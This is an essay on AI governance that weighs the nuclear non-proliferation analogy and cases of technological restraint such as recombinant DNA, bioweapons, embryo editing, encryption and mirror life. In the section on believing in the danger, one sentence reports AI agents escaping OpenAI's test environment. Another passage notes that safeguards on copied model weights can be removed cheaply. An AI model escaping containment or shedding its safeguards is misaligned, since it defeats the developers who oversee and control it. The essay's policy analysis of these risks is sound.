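In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. He relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, describes the study in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. McNamara listed eight countries that might build a bomb by 1973, but only China and Israel had one by then. Of the others, India tested one in 1974, South Africa later built six and dismantled them, and Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never built any. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

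Most experts were as pessimistic as Kennedy and assumed that any country able to make a bomb would make one. Robichaud thinks they were right about countries' ability, since even North Korea eventually managed it, but wrong about their intentions. From the 1950s, a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, and most decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left in their territory in return for economic and security assistance.

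Other governments worked to make acquiring the bomb harder and less attractive. After India's test, exporters agreed on a list of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and the United States and the Soviet Union pressed their allies to forgo the bomb in return for protection. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Inspections were weaker than their reputation, because under a basic agreement each government declares which sites and materials the inspectors may check. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It then wrote stricter rules, but these apply only in the 140 states that have accepted them. Robichaud still expects a careful and patient cheater to succeed.

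Keeping the number of nuclear states small has involved force as a last resort. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In 2023, Afina and Lewis credited the IAEA with helping to prevent proliferation in Iran "thus far", but in June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

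People disagree about how much of this the treaty itself achieved. The Washington Free Beacon says there were five recognised nuclear states when the NPT was ratified and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. This count is a little unfair to the treaty, because Robichaud dates Israel's first bomb to 1967, before the treaty existed, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Only North Korea joined and then left to build a weapon. But most of the countries in the treaty have little interest in breaking it, so it is not an obvious success either.

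The Free Beacon argues more convincingly that American power did more than the treaty. Most US allies stopped short of a bomb because they believed the United States would defend them. Now that they are less sure, most South Koreans want their own nuclear weapons, and Japanese leaders openly discuss the role of such weapons in their country's defence. Robichaud concedes much of this, comparing the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and counting security guarantees among the main reasons for its later success. However, American protection cannot explain why neutral Sweden never built a bomb. It also does little to explain why Argentina and Brazil never did, since both had weapons programmes and at first refused to join the treaty. Robichaud gives more weight to a norm that grew up around the treaty, which now has 191 signatories, most of whom see little value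 in nuclear weapons.

Because security guarantees, export controls, sanctions and the norm against nuclear weapons reinforced one another, nobody can say what the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have done alone. An AI treaty would need similar support, and it is hard to see what would replace the security guarantees. The Free Beacon argues that cyberattacks are already so common that no sane leader would give up advanced security tools and trust somebody else to punish attackers.

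The regime also did much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other.

### Uranium, chips and copied software

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt they are close enough. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. In their view, export controls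 give governments time, and governments have to decide how to use it.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024) are also sceptical of the comparison, but they see one fortunate similarity, which is that both technologies need a physical input. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. This supply is concentrated enough to make frontier training a matter for two governments, at least for now.

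Restricting an AI capability once somebody has reached it is not enough, because others can reach it with less computing each year. McNamara worried that the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five. At the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by that much in roughly eight to 18 months. Toner makes the same point with a thought experiment about bombs that need less uranium every year. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that even supporters of controls on computing acknowledge this limit. The likeness between chips and uranium therefore supports watching large clusters and restricting exports for a time, but gives little support to a permanent ban on possession.

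Knowledge has leaked in both fields. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. In a study that Hatz summarises, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that security as good as Los Alamos's would still leave rival AI teams close behind. But a spy who stole a bomb design still had to build reactors and plutonium plants, or persuade a government to, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Klyman and Piliero add that intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice a shipment of centrifuges or reactor parts, while a download of model weights looks like any other download. They also say that whoever downloads the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards with a little further training.

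Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, two nuclear policy specialists, made a similar point in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, writing that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anybody can use and improve (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). South Africa could dismantle its six bombs and inspectors could confirm that it had, but nobody can do the same with every copy of a published model. This difference favours measures that work before release, such as testing a model and guarding its weights, over a regime meant to reverse proliferation afterwards.

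### What a country gives up

Less than 10% of the world's energy comes from nuclear power, so countries could accept tight limits on nuclear technology without losing much, whereas AI has uses in most of the economy. Klyman and Piliero think the civilian side of nuclear technology is also easier to separate from the military side. A power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium and without anyone extracting plutonium from its fuel, and US arrangements with nearly 50 countries rely on this. An AI model can't be restricted to peaceful uses in the same way, because one that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

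The line between civilian and military nuclear work is less sharp than it is sometimes made to sound. As Robichaud notes, the NPT allows members to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes, which can bring a country within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking any rule. Still, IAEA inspectors know to look for nuclear material missing from civilian sites. AI has no agreed equivalent, and separating civilian from military work would not help much with systems that escape human control, since a company could lose control of a commercial product.

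Horowitz and Kahn conclude that governments should borrow from bodies that manage widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and work through existing regulators where they can. This is sensible for most uses of AI, but it leaves open what to do about a model that would be dangerous in any use. An aviation regulator assumes that aircraft will fly and tries to make them safe.

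A technology's civilian value can also help a treaty. NPT members promised to forgo weapons partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, offers a similar bargain. Countries that regulate their frontier developers would share in AI's benefits and coordinate to restrict essential inputs to countries that stay outside. AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, so both the reward for joining and the penalty for refusing would be larger. Countries that thought the terms unfair would also be more resentful, and such resentment has troubled the NPT too.

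### Having a bomb and having better AI

A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that even the oldest and crudest one transforms its position in the world. They cite the strikes on Iran as evidence of how much other states will do to prevent that first weapon. A treaty on nuclear weapons can therefore forbid members to cross a line that everyone recognises. AI is more like engines or electricity, in that its effect on a country's position depends on how good the country's technology is. Any line in AI, such as a ceiling on the size of a training run, is somewhat arbitrary, and a country just below it would have most of the capability of a country just above it.

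This difference is usually an argument against treaties, but it could also make some of them easier. If a small lead brings only a small advantage, so does a small violation, and both sides can accept inspections that miss some cheating. The conclusion reverses if the first country to build superintelligence would permanently dominate all the others. In that case AI would be even more all-or-nothing than the bomb, which the United States alone had for four years, and one hidden project might destroy an agreement. Horowitz and Kahn allow that a breakthrough might give one country such dominance, though they call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. Much of the disagreement over how strict inspections must be is about whether AI could give one country that kind of lead.

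CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI resembles the slow and uncertain cascades of a nuclear winter more than the sudden blast of a nuclear war. Its examples are disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media. If AI causes harm in this way, there is no single act for a treaty to forbid, so the comparison supports resilience instead.

### Seeing the project and believing in the danger

Inspectors can detect uranium enrichment from its traces. A large data centre's buildings and power supply are also visible, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers. Daley (2026) suggests in *Proving the Negative* that an agreement could require operators to produce usage logs, and that future chips might use cryptography to prove what they had been doing without revealing how. AI is therefore visible enough for limits on very large sites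 that operators have declared, but the nuclear model offers almost no help with small clusters or research done on paper.

The bomb's danger was also obvious after August 1945. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI. In 2026, agents escaped OpenAI's test environment, which showed that a developer can lose control of a system, but they killed no one. Robichaud compares AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, when physicists could see that harm was possible but anyone who described a mushroom cloud would have sounded like a crank.

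AI has had no Hiroshima, which makes a strict treaty harder to negotiate but does not make the danger any smaller. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion in the 1930s either, yet atomic bombs destroyed two cities in the following decade. Nuclear rules began weak and grew stronger over three decades in response to shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme, so Robichaud advises against despair if the first AI rules look weak. This is good advice if AI gives similar warnings, but the MIRI draft implies that the first unmistakable demonstration of the danger might leave nobody to tighten the rules.

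### Companies and presidents

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still own every one that exists. In 2023, by contrast, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), summarising a paper from OpenAI, reports that private spending on AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country.

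Gibbons, however, sees a similarity in who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The heads of AI companies cannot kill millions in half an hour, but each can decide to release a model that others might later use to do great harm. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with one person holding that power. Gibbons thinks the comparison helps when it draws attention to the same concentration of responsibility in AI.

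If she is right, the comparison supports domestic law at least as much as a treaty. Private ownership is partly an advantage here, because a legislature can license, inspect and fine a company, whereas no one could do that to Stalin's government. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Domestic governance would also make those frameworks more credible, since a government can promise other countries only what it can make its own companies do. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for the activities of its commercial operators.

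### An agency or a Manhattan Project

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and Hassabis has also cited the IAEA as an example. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, instead drew on nuclear history to recommend "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Energy Department later posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

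Both camps think AI matters as much as the bomb did, but they draw on different periods of nuclear history. Supporters of a race look to the years up to 1945, when the United States was trying to get a decisive weapon before its enemies, while supporters of an agency look to the years after 1957, when the main nuclear powers found that they had a common interest. The comparison alone can't establish which period AI is in. That depends on whether a lead in AI would be decisive and lasting, and on whether the leader could control what it had built, so people who have already answered those questions can find a nuclear precedent for either policy.

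The history of the Manhattan Project complicates the case for repeating it, though. An essay at Common Dreams notes that scientists justified their work by the need to beat Nazi Germany to the bomb, even though that threat had largely subsided. An AI project could likewise keep racing against a rival that had slowed down or had never been as close as it seemed. The project's lead was also short. In 1949 an American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months.

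A supporter of the race can answer that being four years ahead was far better than being four years behind, and that with superintelligence a four-year lead might be all anyone needed. The first point is fair. The second assumes that the leader can keep its system under control while hurrying, and the wartime project is little guide to that, because a stored bomb does nothing until somebody drops it. A true Manhattan Project would also put frontier AI under the state, which would remove one of the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons and give up the advantages of an industry that courts and legislatures can supervise.

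### Inspections between two great powers

Much of the criticism so far concerns small actors such as terrorists, hobbyists and start-ups. Defenders of the comparison reply that it can fail for them and still hold for an agreement between the United States and China. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) explain that people often miss this because writers on AI tend to confuse the two main kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspections check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms control verification lets governments check each other's promises, such as a limit on the number of missiles. The ease of copying software is a serious objection to an AI version of IAEA inspections, but it matters much less to two governments that each want to know what the other is doing in its largest data centres.

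In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) draws a similar division, but between kinds of AI rather than kinds of actor. A nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but accessible, Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering. Frontier training fits the first description today, but the same capability will move into the second as it gets cheaper. An agreement between two powers would therefore cover a changing set of models, always those near the frontier.

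American and Soviet negotiators left several precedents for such an agreement. Inspections under the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles were extremely intrusive. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single such missile would have been proof of cheating, whatever its stated purpose. That suggests an AI agreement should cover every training run above a certain size, not only military ones, which would be hard to tell apart from the rest. By contrast, the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance.

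In 1988, American and Soviet scientists also practised checking limits on underground nuclear tests by measuring explosions at each other's test sites. The limits came into force two years after these Joint Verification Experiments. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try out monitoring methods at a few agreed data centres before either government promises to limit anything. Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work now even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and they warn that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification.

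The failure of the first attempt at a complete test ban bears them out. In early 1963, according to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Some inspections were necessary because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. The two sides had other differences too, and they eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

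Daley thinks AI would make this bargain harder, because improving one part of it can damage another. If the parties restrict inspectors' access to protect their secrets, doubts remain, and opponents at home use them to demand more access. Better software for analysing the records would catch more cheating, but it would also let each side infer more about the other's methods.

Cold War agreements also rested partly on a balance that AI may not offer. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whom Gibbons also cites, think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping further spread. They do not expect a comparable AI agreement until the major powers share some idea of what stability would look like. Even with that balance, Washington and Moscow accumulated those 57,000 weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe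 in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the arms control agreements of those decades have since collapsed. Nuclear controls therefore worked best at keeping weapons from smaller states, where AI resembles the bomb least. Their record on restraint between great powers, which the defenders want to use as a precedent, is much more mixed.

An AI agreement might ask for less than the Cold War treaties did. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare any training run above a set size in advance and to let a joint body monitor it. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and the joint body would compare them with lists of chips and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. Each country would only have to want warning of the other's large training runs. It would not have to stop developing AI or accept the other as its equal. A country that expected a small lead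 to last a few months might well agree to that, but one that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to.

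## Technologies that were stopped, slowed or not

Nuclear weapons have been partly restrained, but their main ingredient is scarce. A technology that many people can pursue with ordinary equipment seems harder to stop. Five cases, four from biology and one from software, test whether it can be done. The relevant factors in each are how many people could do the work, what it cost, whether outsiders could see it, what someone gained by violating the restraint, and who enforced it.

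### A seven-month pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or splice DNA from animal viruses into them. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

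The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments would need stronger containment, including weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American work, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them within about three years, as experiments accumulated without any sign of harm.

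Perhaps a few dozen laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The experiments were cheap and easy to hide, but a scientist who broke the pause could not claim credit without admitting the violation. The temptation to break the rules grew once money was involved. In 1977 a University of California team trying to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule the NIH had not yet certified, and later said it had destroyed the material. A year later the start-up Genentech produced human insulin before its university rivals, partly because it built the gene chemically and so avoided the strictest rules.

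Asilomar was a short delay followed by regulation. It shows that scientists can stop work together at short notice, but it is little evidence that anyone can prevent a profitable technology, because nobody at Asilomar was trying to prevent one.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined, but the convention has no inspection body. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

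The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and soon afterwards greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which appeared to make vaccines and other medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat. Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. South Africa also pursued biological weapons in secret in the 1980s, according to Think Global Health.

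Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the Americans had no good way to prove they were not.

Even so, most of the states that could make biological weapons appear not to have done so. Weak demand explains this better than cost or visibility, because a country with a vaccine industry already has much of the equipment and a good cover story. When President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, his advisers considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also saw no sense in showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The ban has lasted half a century among governments that mostly did not want the weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from making them.

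### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass on the change. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, developed in 2012, made this cheap enough for many university laboratories and fertility clinics to attempt. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead before the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to its use, but they had no power to enforce this.

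In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. He had used forged ethics papers, and several American scientists knew of his plans but did not make them public, so most of the world learned about the experiment after the twins were born. The medical benefit was small because clinics can already wash a father's sperm to avoid passing on HIV. He could expect fame, and for a few days many people thought he might go unpunished. A Chinese court then sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

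Restraint grew stronger after the breach. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but the health ministry called this premature. Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries in 2020 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none that expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. By late 2025 nobody else had announced the birth of a child from an edited embryo. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) finds this restraint notable because countries hold back without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks genetic engineering would make them more competitive.

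But demand may be growing. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had considered working in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will not go beyond research unless the technique proves safe. Prison deterred scientists who might have copied He, but a well-funded company can choose to work in a country whose laws allow embryo editing.

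### Why export controls on encryption collapsed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. At the start of the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and in practice companies could freely export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long as trying every 40-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in about eight days using spare time on his institute's computers.

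Officials wanted to keep reading the messages of criminals and foreign governments. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the government also proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. The programmer was Phil Zimmermann, whose program PGP had spread abroad over the internet in 1991. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. By then opponents were wearing T-shirts printed with encryption code, and MIT Press had published PGP's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover print. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

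The mathematics behind encryption was public, thousands of programmers around the world could use it, and copying a finished program cost almost nothing. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and online shopping could not grow without secure payments. Federal courts also ruled that source code is speech. In January 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most of the export controls on encryption.

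The export controls on encryption had some effect while they lasted. American companies made the leading browsers, and for most of the 1990s people elsewhere usually got the version with weak encryption. But this delayed strong encryption mainly for ordinary customers, because a criminal or a foreign ministry could download PGP. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys. A published AI model is more like encryption software than like any of the biological cases, because both are finished products that anyone can copy.

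### A warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

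In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some of them had spent years working towards it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might barely respond to reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, so mirror versions of these bacteria could probably grow in the wild. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. They saw little benefit in making mirror bacteria, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them.

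They recommended that governments ban research aimed at making mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that nobody produce a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Funders had been interested in such work until recently. In 2019, two American universities received grants worth nearly $4 million to design and build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all work aimed at creating mirror life had stopped by the spring of 2025. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating it after a meeting that February, again at Asilomar. In July 2026 the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The policy doesn't bind laboratories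 that take no federal money, though they might lose eligibility for it later. According to the policy, stopping all American entities would require a new law.

Not everyone agrees with the warnings about mirror life. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should still work. Some speakers at a National Academies workshop thought it too early to identify measures for reducing the risk, or suggested that natural barriers may limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. A scientist who shares these doubts has less reason to hold back. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect that anyone who still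 pursues mirror life will reject the warnings, believe the risks are controllable, or imagine that mirror life would make a controllable weapon.

Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Cells use ribosomes to assemble proteins. A mirror ribosome would help chemists make mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be well short of a mirror cell, because otherwise even a small breach would put the world at risk. He also thinks mirror life is easier to govern than most technologies, because its benefits come mostly from mirror molecules, which are not very dangerous, rather than from mirror bacteria, which are.

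The high cost of creating mirror life helps prevent it for now. An 80,000 Hours interview with James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, gives an estimate of $500 million to $1 billion from today's starting point, at least 125 times the two 2019 grants combined. But the price may fall, and *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international guardrails well before creation becomes possible. Kalra and her co-authors want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. Such a promise is sensible if a mirror bacterium would harm the country that made it as much as any other. A government is less likely to make the same promise about a technology it expects will help it win wars.

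### What the cases have in common

The numbers of capable actors in the table are rough, because nobody kept a register.

| Case | Capable actors | Cost and visibility | Gain from breaking ranks | Who enforced restraint | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories in 1974 | Cheap; easy to hide until publication | Scientific credit, later large profits | Fellow scientists, then funders | Seven-month pause; rules eased within about three years |
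| Biological weapons | Dozens of states | Affordable for a state; easy to hide in civilian plants | Doubtful military value, especially for nuclear powers | Each government policed itself | Over 50 years for most states; the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Heritable genome editing | Hundreds of laboratories and clinics, or more | Cheap; easy to hide until a birth | Fame; little medical benefit so far | National laws, hospitals and funders | One known breach, in 2018; no other announced birth by late 2025 |
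| Strong encryption | Thousands of programmers | Almost free to copy; very hard to see | Large sales and private communication | The US government | About a decade for ordinary software |
| Mirror life | None yet | $500 million to $1 billion; some specialised supplies are traceable | Little known benefit | Scientists and funders | Two years so far, before anyone could break it |

What people stood to gain from a technology helps explain which restraints lasted. Restraint lasted longest where the technology offered little that people could not get another way, and it gave way where companies saw large sales. The number of capable actors does not explain the difference. More people can probably edit an embryo today than could splice DNA in 1974, yet the restraint on embryo editing has lasted much longer. Low cost and ease of hiding are not decisive either, since biological weapons and edited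 embryos are both fairly cheap and easy to hide.

Restraints also worked better when violators needed publicity. He Jiankui could not become famous without exposing himself to arrest, and a biologist in 1974 could not publish a forbidden experiment without admitting to it. The Soviet army did not seek recognition for its anthrax program, so the disapproval of other scientists did not deter it. A company that secretly trained a forbidden AI model would be an intermediate case, because it would have to reveal something to sell the model but could use it privately for its own research.

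In the biological cases, people could also give up the dangerous activity and keep most of the benefit. Vaccine makers kept working after 1972, and chemists still make mirror molecules. But the same encryption program protected both a bank's customers and criminals, and much of AI has this problem too.

Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule. There were large profits to be made from encryption, and only one government seriously tried to hold it back, so either fact could explain why that effort collapsed.

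### Is restraint commoner than it looks?

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because they remember the wrong cases. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In an online comment, Maas said his longlist had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed checking.

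Maas thinks the usual picture of history suffers from selection bias. The weapons that states built and the treaties that failed to stop them are well known, while weapons that nobody built get little attention. When historians do find one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Almost any abandoned project can then be explained as a technical dead end rather than as restraint.

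These 160 cases are a good reason to distrust the claim that restraint never works, but they don't show how often it works. The number would be impressive if there had been 200 tempting technologies but not if there had been 10,000, and nobody has counted the total. Hidden failures also make restraint look more successful than it was. In 1985, a historian relying on public information could have listed the biological weapons ban as a success, with some suspicions about Sverdlovsk, while the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

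The reasons for restraint also matter. Maas's list includes mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, and a Soviet computer network that failed because of bureaucratic infighting. Such cases show that technology follows no fixed path, but they are of little use to a government that wants to stop something on purpose. Maas also credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam in 1972, five years before the treaty against such methods opened for signature.

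Grace also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Regulators also hold back valuable things on purpose. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also objects to treating a temporary delay as worthless.

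An obvious objection is that most restrained technologies offered little profit or military advantage. A bomb that could destroy a continent, for example, has little use when smaller ones will do. AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, tried to meet this objection in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by looking only for cases where someone could have expected to capture substantial value but held back over harms that would fall on others. By October 2023, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the group had investigated three cases and listed 11 more as plausible, including human genetic engineering and various weapons.

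Besides nuclear power, the cases investigated are geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have still prevented most of the research. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first such trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

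These sums are huge, but the best reason for doubt is Korzekwa's own point that nobody knows who could have collected them. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone. Pfizer would not necessarily have sold more vaccine by finishing a month or two earlier. An AI company, by contrast, can charge its customers, and Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power.

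His cases suggest that restraint is easiest when a field is young and its scientific community is small. A taboo among climate scientists kept geoengineering research rare until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it. The number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years, so one respected member of a community can undo its restraint. Mirror life is still a young field with few researchers, but AI has many thousands who have already built careers on it.

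Maas concedes that AI lacks other features that made past technologies easier to stop. Some abandoned projects needed many years of work before they produced anything useful, so a government could cancel them without giving up any income. Others belonged to a single institution that could decide to stop. AI development brings in money at every step, and many companies and governments are working on it.

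Grace argues that there is no economic incentive to build superintelligence if it would probably destroy whoever built it. This is right, but it will deter only builders who believe this. The supporters of mirror-life research changed their minds after studying the danger, when they had little to lose by stopping. AI companies would have to change theirs while each new model was still making money, and without agreement about which model would be too dangerous.

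Korzekwa warns that a ban on AI may have to meet a higher standard than past bans did. The risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount built. Two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one, so a ban that stopped most of them removed most of the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, the record on edited embryos, with one known breach among hundreds of capable laboratories, would not be good enough.

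## How fast AI spreads and how long a pause could last

A halt on AI lasts until somebody builds the systems that others have stopped building. How soon that could happen depends partly on how far other developers are behind the leaders, which several organisations now measure.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, by an average of four months since the start of the year. It compared the models using a single score that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag from the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The average lag rises to six months if an open-weight model must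 score strictly higher to count as having caught up. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average lag was three months.

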